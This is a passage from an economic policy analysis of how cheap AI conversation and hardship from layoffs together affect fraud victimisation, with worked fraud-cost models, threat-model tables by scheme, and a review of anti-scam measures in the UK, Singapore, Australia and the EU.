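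Something other than cost may instead limit the fraudster. If platforms closed fake accounts fast enough to hold approaches at their original level of about 25,800, cheaper conversations would add no victims. The shock would still raise the number of victims by half, to about 756.

AI could also improve how fraudsters sort viable targets from other people, which matters most when false leads are expensive. At a slope of 100, a fraudster in Herley's model who can tell the two apart 90 per cent of the time reaches 5 per cent of viable targets. If the fraudster can do so 99 per cent of the time, the share rises to 59 per cent. Better sorting adds no victims for a fraudster who already pursues everyone.

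The model assumes that the fraudster knows all the quantities in the equation and has no competitors. Herley argues that real fraudsters have to be more cautious, because they can run out of money before they find a victim. A fraudster who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and has a one in 1,000 chance of success each time has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no victim. At $1 per attempt, the same budget pays for 10,000 attempts, and that chance falls to less than one in 20,000. Cheap conversation may therefore bring in small operators who could not have survived a run of failures.

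### When victims have less to lose

A shock also reduces what people have, which the example so far leaves out. The next table lowers the gain per victim after the shock and keeps everything else the same.

| | Gain per victim | Victims without AI | Total gain without AI | Victims with AI | Total gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | $2,000 | 505 | $1.01 million | 1,000 | $2.00 million |
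| After it | $2,000 | 1,142 | $2.28 million | 1,500 | $3.00 million |
| After it | $1,000 | 571 | $0.57 million | 1,500 | $1.50 million |
| After it | $500 | 286 | $0.14 million | 1,500 | $0.75 million |

Without AI, having less money largely protects people from fraud. If the fraudster's gain halves, the shock raises the number of victims by only 13 per cent, and if the gain falls below about $880, there are fewer victims than before the shock. With AI, there are 1,500 victims in every case, and the fraudster would keep pursuing everyone until the gain fell to about $130.

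When the gain halves, AI and hardship together produce more victims than adding or multiplying their separate effects would suggest. Multiplying gives 2.2 times as many victims as at the start, while the model gives 3.0 times. This is the best theoretical case that AI and hardship amplify each other, and it doesn't require hardship to impair anyone's judgement or AI to be unusually persuasive.

With AI and a gain of $1,000, the shock raises the number of victims by 50% but reduces the total stolen by 25%, so an agency that tracked only total losses would record an improvement.

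### Threat-model entries by kind of fraud

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack whom, how, at what cost and with what result. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that traditional threat models, which require protection against every possible attack, are unsuitable for financially motivated crime against billions of internet users. These criminals have to make a profit, so they must either keep costs low as they reach more people or find viable targets efficiently. A useful threat model entry for fraud therefore has to cover the fraudster's costs and gains as well as the means of attack.

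The entries below apply this to the schemes that hardship makes more relevant. No dataset measures the timings, so they are estimates based on how each kind of hardship develops.

| Kind of fraud | Who becomes exposed | What the fraudster gains | What AI makes cheaper | How soon after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake jobs | People looking for work | Fees, identity documents, money mules | First contact and interviews | Hours to weeks |
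| Task scams | People who need extra income, with or without a job | Repeated deposits | Coaching and fake group chats | Weeks to months |
| Debt and mortgage relief | Borrowers who fall behind | Advance fees | Tailored offers and answers to doubts | Months |
| Fake benefit agencies | People who claim benefits or relief | Bank details, diverted payments, fees | Official-looking messages in many languages | Days after a new payment begins |
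| Investment fraud | People with savings or redundancy pay | Large transfers | Weeks of trust-building | At once for redundancy pay, otherwise likely to fall |
| Political manipulation | Voters with a new grievance | Votes, donations or unrest | One-to-one argument | By the next election or protest |

AI probably changes fake-job scams more than investment fraud, because job scams take less from each victim. The BBB put the median loss to employment scams at $1,000. If a scammer stands to gain that much and has a 1 per cent chance of success, a person is worth pursuing only if a false lead costs less than about $10. The average loss in the investment complaints that the FBI received was $118,500, so at the same chance of success a fraudster could spend almost $1,200 on each false lead. Investment fraudsters could already afford human labour before AI, but AI may change how they treat people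 with little money, whom the romance-investment operators used to drop.

Investment complaints fell in places that lost jobs, but redundancy pay could increase them, because it gives people a large sum to invest just as their income stops.

These timings mean one household can be exposed to several schemes in turn. A woman who loses her job may hear from a fake recruiter that afternoon. Two months later, with her savings running low, she might sign up for a task scam, and after missing mortgage payments she might look for debt relief. Her exposure to fake recruiters falls when she finds work, but her debts and her exposure to fake debt relief may last for years. If one of the schemes succeeds, she may become a target for another. Herley notes that people who have fallen for a scam may be more likely to fall for a related one that promises to recover their money.

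A shock can also help fraudsters by giving many people the same problem at once. Herley shows that dividing the viable targets into 20 groups, each of which needs a different scam, can reduce the number of victims by a factor of 17, because it is harder to profit from each small group. A mass layoff does the reverse. After the layoffs at Epic, for example, a single fake job offer from another games company could plausibly have interested many people. AI helps fraudsters target the groups that remain separate, because it can rewrite the offer for a nurse or an accountant at almost no cost.

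For some schemes, a shock changes the size of the population but not the share who are viable. If 50 per cent more people display an "open to work" banner, a fraudster who contacts only those people has 50 per cent more to contact, but each may be no more likely to pay than before. The best stopping point in the equation doesn't depend on the size of the population, so the number of victims would rise by 50 per cent with or without AI.

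### Amplification or coincidence

Fraud can rise when layoffs and rapid AI adoption coincide, even if neither increases the other's effect on fraud. To show amplification, researchers would have to find that a shock of the same size adds more victims when fraudsters have AI than when they don't. The invented figures below are victims per 100,000 people.

| | No AI, no layoffs | No AI, layoffs | AI, no layoffs | AI, layoffs |
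|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 100 | 120 | 200 | 220 |
| Effects multiply | 100 | 120 | 200 | 240 |
| More than multiply | 100 | 120 | 200 | 280 |

In the first row, the two trends coincide but do not interact, since layoffs add 20 victims whether or not fraudsters use AI. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would see fraud more than double and might wrongly attribute the increase to an interaction.

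The second row is harder to classify. Layoffs raise fraud by 20 per cent in both periods, but they add 40 victims with AI and only 20 without it. This is amplification for a charity planning how many people it will have to help, but not for a psychologist who wants to know whether AI influences people in hardship more strongly than others. Only the third row would suggest that it might.

An elasticity measures proportional change, so it can miss the second kind of amplification. If complaints have an elasticity of −1 with respect to employment, a 5 per cent fall in employment adds about 53 complaints to a base of 1,000 and 158 to a base of 3,000. Raval and Rosenbaum could repeat their comparison of metropolitan areas using complaints from 2023 onwards. A stronger proportional link between job losses and job scams would point to the third row, while an unchanged link with a higher base of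 complaints would point to the second.

Even that test would have trouble isolating the effect of AI. Fraudsters everywhere gained access to AI at about the same time, and they also took up task scams and cryptocurrency payments in those years. If layoffs began to have a larger effect after 2023, any of these changes could be the reason. Comparing types of fraud would help, because AI should matter more for schemes that depend on conversation than for card fraud.

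Ohio may offer a test. Employers there announced 15,790 job cuts in November 2026, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to the *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). Researchers could compare the change in job-scam complaints in Ohio with the change in other states, and then with what happened after similar waves of layoffs before 2023.

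### AI as a cause of job loss

The model treats the shock and AI as separate, but AI could cause the shock by putting people out of work while also making fraud cheaper. In the first worked example, AI would then cause the whole threefold increase in victims.

Evidence so far shows AI-related layoffs on a small scale. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November the number rose to 20,992, bringing the year's total to 142,393, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures.

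These counts depend on what employers say. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports doubts that labour data support the explanation. The counts also miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's modelling in June put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend. But a marketing manager who loses her job can't easily become an electrician, and the construction work ends when the building is finished.

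There is no mass unemployment in the wider labour market. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent only because people left the labour force. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent in a year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so for now more Americans are probably under pressure from prices than from layoffs. Task scams also attract people who have jobs, which makes them a more immediate concern than the unemployment rate suggests.

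AI-related layoffs can have added very little to the number of viable targets, on a rough calculation. The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month. If each person spent six months out of work, about 30,000 would be looking for a job at any time, or less than 0.02 per cent of American workers. Even if all of them became viable targets, the viable share in the worked example would rise only from 1 to 1.02 per cent, far below 1.5 per cent.

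The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs gives much larger numbers for a scenario in which AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. He estimates that up to 9 per cent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June he put this at about 15 million people over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 job losses a month, and if each job search took six months, 750,000 people would be looking for work at any time. If unemployment made a tenth of them viable targets, the viable share would still rise only to about 1.05 per cent.

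However, the losses might not be spread evenly over time. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable when the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. He concludes that AI could make the next downturn worse. This history supports his point about timing but doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace. If he is right, many AI-related layoffs would come when new jobs were scarcest and fraudsters could already hold conversations very cheaply.

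Experts also take the possibility of severe job losses seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. On average, those who rated "inequality & unemployment" put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 11 per cent, even with cost-effective precautions. These estimates are opinions, not measurements. The experts also judged each risk separately and weren't asked whether unemployment would make fraud worse.

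Hardship can also grow without many layoffs if people take longer to find work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that finding a job already takes about five weeks longer, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest. For example, a job seeker who receives four fake offers a week would receive 80 during a 20-week search and 100 during a 25-week search, even if neither layoffs nor the weekly number of scams increased.

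Young people who never get a first job don't appear in any count of layoffs. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower. Most new graduates have little to steal, so fraudsters who paid human staff had reason to ignore many of them, but these graduates are worth pursuing when each false lead costs $1.

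## When protective measures should be applied

Governments, banks and employers can protect people from fraud at all times, step up protection when the economy worsens, or act after an event in one person's life, such as a layoff or a first benefit claim. The best choice depends on how quickly fraudsters exploit the hardship and on what these institutions can find out in time.

Permanent protection, such as a right to a refund, requires no information about the economy or anyone's finances. It already covers someone who hears from a fake recruiter within hours of a layoff, as Nick Russell did. It carries no stigma because it applies to everyone. But everyone also bears the cost, including people who never send money to a scammer.

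If a shock is to trigger protective measures, the indicator used to detect it must move early. Official unemployment figures come out monthly, and a government that waited for three bad months would act too late to protect people from the first fake job offers, though it could still act before many people sought debt relief. A national indicator also doesn't show local trouble, such as the wave of job cuts announced in Ohio in November 2026 while national unemployment fell. A government could also warn people about the wrong type of fraud, since complaints about investment fraud fall in places that lose jobs.

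Protection triggered by a personal event can be much faster. An employer knows about a layoff before anyone else, a benefits office learns of it when the person claims, and a lender notices the first missed payment. But a bank would have to get this information from one of them or guess it from a missing salary, and the customer may just have moved her salary to another bank. A shared list of people who have just lost their jobs would also be valuable to a fraudster who stole it. A customer may also feel stigmatized if she finds that her bank questions her payments because she claims benefits, and she may hide her situation next time. An employer can avoid most of these problems by giving the same advice to everyone it lays off.

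False alarms are a problem for any measure that stops payments, because so few payments are fraudulent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system, in the year from October 2024. Suppose a bank's software held half of the fraudulent money and 1 per cent of the genuine money. For every £1 million sent, it would stop £58 of fraud and delay about £10,000 of genuine payments, or £172 for each pound of fraud stopped. Among customers with three times the usual rate of fraud, that figure would fall to £57. Targeting customers at greater risk would therefore help a good deal, but most of the money delayed would still be genuine.

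### Warnings and training

The best time for a warning depends on how quickly people forget it. Suppose a warning halves the chance that someone falls for a fake recruiter, and that this benefit halves every three months. A warning sent to everyone once a year would reduce the risk by an average of 17 per cent when someone lost their job, while the same warning in the layoff letter would reduce it by 50 per cent. Six months after the letter, when the person might be looking for debt relief, the reduction would be only about 12 per cent, so a lender would need to give a new warning after a missed payment. But if the benefit took two years to halve, the yearly campaign would still reduce the risk by 42 per cent on average, and there would be little reason to identify people who had lost their jobs.

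Timing a warning well is better than repeating it constantly. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review of research for the Payment Systems Regulator, argues that people who see warnings too often grow tired of them and click through out of habit. It recommends fewer warnings, aimed at risky payments. It also points out that some customers have already decided to pay by the time they reach the payment screen and want to finish quickly. A warning on the marketplace or messaging app where they meet the fraudster might work better.

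The evidence for these recommendations comes mostly from experiments with simulated payments or from other fields. Axiom Economics cites an exercise in which people assessed their own financial risks and then became less susceptible to fraud in hypothetical situations. It acknowledges that researchers know less about what works in real life, and that similar prompts in other areas have sometimes had only small effects. General tips can also do harm. Kubilay and colleagues found that such tips made people in Kenya more suspicious of genuine messages.

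Training can be more realistic than a list of tips. From March to August 2026, Singapore ran a pilot in which automated callers imitated fraudsters posing as government officials. Nearly 5,000 people had taken part by late August, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the training helps participants resist real scam calls, or how long any benefit lasts. The police could test both by calling a random half of the participants again after three months and the other half after a year.

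A warning may also work better on people who have already been defrauded. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market Behavior* (2022) studied how Americans responded when the credit bureau Equifax announced a huge data breach in 2017. Past victims of identity theft were more likely than others to freeze their credit reports, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. They may have taken the danger more seriously or simply known how to arrange a freeze.

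Matching the warning to the event also matters. Based on Anderson's survey, a letter warning about fake debt relief would be three and a half times as likely to reach a future victim if lenders sent it only to over-indebted people. The same targeting would not improve the odds for a warning about fake prizes.

### Refunds and payment delays in the UK

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank now loses money if it lets fraudsters open accounts. Firms can deduct up to £100 from each refund and can refuse one if the customer was not careful enough. A separate change in the law, also from October 2024, lets firms hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days.

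Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the year after the refund rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. But firms also said in interviews that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls, including payment holds.

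Whether the benefits exceed the costs is less certain. Frontier Economics takes the £73 million reduction and subtracts the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses to scams involving international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase by pushing fraudsters abroad, the true reduction would be £34 million, less than the cost. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule. Many victims of investment scams had also not yet reported them when the researchers collected their data.

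The rule seems to do less for small losses than for large ones. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of low-value purchase and advance-fee scams. The £100 deduction can leave someone who loses £150 with a refund of only £50. Firms have to treat vulnerable customers more generously, but the share of claims in which they classed the customer as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 per cent. Someone who has just lost their job might therefore have £100 deducted at one bank and nothing at another.

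Frontier Economics found no evidence for critics' fear that people would become careless if they expected a refund. However, only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, and it couldn't have made the others careless. Only half of victims asked for a refund. Telling people about the right when they lose a job or first claim a benefit would cost little and would help those who most need the money.

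In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator promises a consultation by the end of 2026 on applying the reimbursement rule more consistently. On 1 December 2026, a European Parliament committee approved rules that would make banks refund losses from some kinds of scam in full, according to Executive Digest's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026).

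### Singapore's power to restrict accounts

A refund helps after the loss, but some victims keep paying even when their bank or family tells them they are dealing with a fraudster. Since 1 July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. The order can stop transfers, cash withdrawals and new borrowing. Police consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025). An order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days (The Standard, *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*). It stays in force during an appeal (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*).

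Police have rarely used the power. By 15 February 2026 they had issued 12 orders, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had reached the 180-day limit, and police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. A person can believe a fraudster for longer than 180 days, so they may still be at risk when an order reaches the limit.

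The orders are hard on anyone with little money. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for access to their own money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. Banks could in principle exempt regular bills and small payments, but they told the government that this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize them. Such an order suits someone whom a fraudster is actively deceiving, but imposing it on people only because they had lost their jobs would cause far more hardship than it prevented.

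Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9 per cent. Losses to job scams fell by 45.5 per cent, to S$34.9 million. A dozen orders cannot explain a change of that size when the country had 16,821 scam cases in those six months. The Singapore Police Force credits many measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta and the disruption of 47,500 phone lines linked to scams. These measures operated at the same time, so the totals don't show which worked.

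### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia is making the companies that fraudsters rely on share responsibility for stopping scams. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025, and in May 2026 the government chose banks, telecoms companies and large digital platforms as the first sectors it will cover. These companies will have to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams and respond to victims. Most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the country's financial regulator. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per breach and says victims will also be able to sue for damages.

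Including platforms and phone companies in protective measures matters for job and task scams, which usually start with a message. A bank can act only when the victim is about to pay, whereas a messaging service could block a fake recruiter's account before the first conversation. Blocking accounts also matters more now that AI lets scammers hold conversations with little effort.

The Australian government also wants companies to automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000 (Australian Treasury, *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams*, 2026). This would help households without savings, which might be unable to pay the rent while waiting for a full investigation. It could also attract false claims, because nobody would investigate small losses closely. In the UK, firms rejected only 0.2 per cent of claims as fraudulent, but some suspected more false claims than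 they could prove. The Australian rules were still in draft in late October 2026, and there will be no results to evaluate until well after March 2027.

### Limits on personal data

Fraudsters need information to find people in financial trouble and to write convincing messages, so restricting that information could protect people before a fraudster contacts them. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea using Apple's April 2021 requirement that iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022, only 17 per cent of users had agreed to be tracked.

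The change did not affect Android phones, so the researchers compared American postcodes with different shares of iPhone users. After the change, postcodes where the iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher had 6.1 per cent fewer complaints to the CFPB. The fall was concentrated in complaints about misuse of personal data, such as identity theft, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. The researchers estimate that Apple's change reduced fraud losses by about $274 million a year.

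iPhone users differ from Android users in many ways, and in 2021 fraud was also changing because of the pandemic. However, complaints had followed similar trends in both kinds of postcode before Apple's change. Bian and colleagues also studied the opposite change. In 2017 the United States repealed privacy rules for internet providers before they took effect, and financial fraud then rose in areas whose providers had poor data practices. The pandemic can't explain that result.

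Limits on tracking probably have a smaller effect on persuasion. The researchers found a weaker effect in the broader FTC data, which include many scams that don't depend on stolen data. The limits also can't hide what people disclose themselves, such as a layoff they announce on LinkedIn. Still, they work without anyone having to identify who is in trouble. A government could not achieve the same result by acting after a shock, because data that companies have already sold stay in circulation.

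### The EU ban on exploiting economic vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act deals directly with AI that takes advantage of hardship. It applies when four conditions hold together:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
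- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI system that picked out people in debt and pressed them to pay an upfront fee for worthless debt relief would probably meet all four conditions, even if the company did not intend the harm, because the effect is enough. A chatbot that persuaded laid-off workers to change their votes would be a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to show significant harm.

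Protection for people who suffer an economic shock depends largely on whether a "specific" situation has to be a lasting one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) focus mainly on long-term disadvantage, but also allow temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness to count. One example is an AI system that targets people who live in poor areas and are desperate for money with advertisements for predatory financial products. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

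The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a 2026 review that the rules for enforcing it would apply only from 2 August 2026. In March 2026, the official list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission gained its own investigative powers in August, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. No decision under Article 5(1)(b) appears to have been published so far.

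Even strict enforcement would have little effect on criminal gangs outside Europe, which already ignore the laws against fraud. The ban is more likely to restrain lenders, brokers and advertisers that operate legally and have something to lose. These firms also know the most about their customers' finances, so they could use AI to exploit hardship more precisely than a fraudster who has to guess.

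### Relief payments and identity checks

A government that pays relief quickly has less time to stop thieves from claiming in other people's names, as many did during the pandemic. But slow payment leaves honest claimants without money, and more of them may turn to a fraudster who promises it sooner.

Suppose a programme receives 100,000 claims for $1,000 each, of which 5 per cent are fraudulent. An identity check would catch 80 per cent of the frauds but delay every payment by two weeks. It would save $4 million, or about $42 for each of the 95,000 honest claimants, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs them less than that on average. Someone who can borrow $1,000 at 40 per cent a year would pay about $15 in interest for the two weeks. Someone who has to use a payday lender charging $15 per $100 would pay $150.

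A more selective check that caught just as many frauds but delayed only 10 per cent of honest claimants would be worthwhile as long as the delay cost each of them less than about $421. The agency could reduce the harm from delays further by paying part of the money at once. Both options are easier if the agency builds and tests the checks before a recession, when a mistake affects fewer people.

The agency also has to protect claimants from impersonators, because fake relief messages can appear within days of an announcement. It could choose one website and one phone number in advance and state in every announcement that it never charges a fee. Singapore plans to test a single recognisable prefix for calls from the authorities. If claimants learn the prefix before a crisis, they won't have to work out which calls are genuine during it.

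### Whether agencies gain or lose capacity

In March 2021, Congress gave the FTC an extra $30.4 million for consumer protection, including $24 million to hire full-time staff. It had also given the agency new powers to fine people for scams related to COVID-19. Raval and Rosenbaum cite this as an example of policymakers adjusting enforcement to the economy. But the money came almost a year after unemployment had peaked, and new investigators need time to build cases. Congress was also responding to an exceptional crisis, so it might provide no extra money in an ordinary recession.

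Most American states have to balance their budgets, so they may cut the offices that handle consumer complaints when tax revenue falls. Even an agency that keeps all its staff can fall behind. If debt collection complaints rose by 33 per cent, as Raval and Rosenbaum's estimate implies for a 5 per cent fall in employment, the same staff would have a quarter less time for each complaint.

Australia's financial complaints body will face a similar strain even without a recession. It received a record 119,949 complaints in 2025–26, including 6,706 about scams, and will begin hearing disputes under the new scams framework in March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*).

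Governments could avoid delays in funding enforcement by linking its budget to unemployment in advance, much as spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically when people lose their jobs. The extra money should go mainly to investigating debt, benefit and identity fraud. Spreading it evenly across all types of fraud would pay for more investigators of investment fraud just as complaints about it were falling.

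### A schedule of measures

In this schedule, "evidence" means researchers have measured an effect on fraud or people's behaviour, and "inference" means the timing follows from how the fraud works. No study has tested any of these measures specifically during a recession.

| When | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before a shock | Limit tracking and the sale of personal data | Evidence for identity theft and similar fraud, inference for job and debt scams |
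| Before a shock | Make sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunds | Evidence of lower losses, but without a comparison group |
| Before a shock | Require platforms and phone companies to block scammers | Inference, since Australia's duties start in 2027 |
| Before a shock | Ban AI that exploits economic hardship | Inference, with no known enforcement |
| Before a shock | Build identity checks and a single official contact route for relief | Inference |
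| Before a shock | Link enforcement budgets to unemployment | Inference |
| During, on the day of a layoff | Warn about fake recruiters and explain refund rights | Inference from how quickly fake recruiters make contact |
| During, when relief begins | Pay part at once and check risky claims before paying the rest | Inference |
| During, after a first missed payment | Warn about fake debt relief and offer a repayment plan | Evidence on who is at risk, inference that a warning helps |
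| At any time, when a victim keeps paying a scammer | Restrict the person's accounts but allow living expenses | Inference, with only 12 orders in Singapore by February 2026 |
| After a shock | Keep investigators on debt-relief fraud until arrears fall | Inference |
| After a fraud or data breach | Help victims freeze their credit reports | Evidence that past victims are readier to act, inference that this prevents further fraud |
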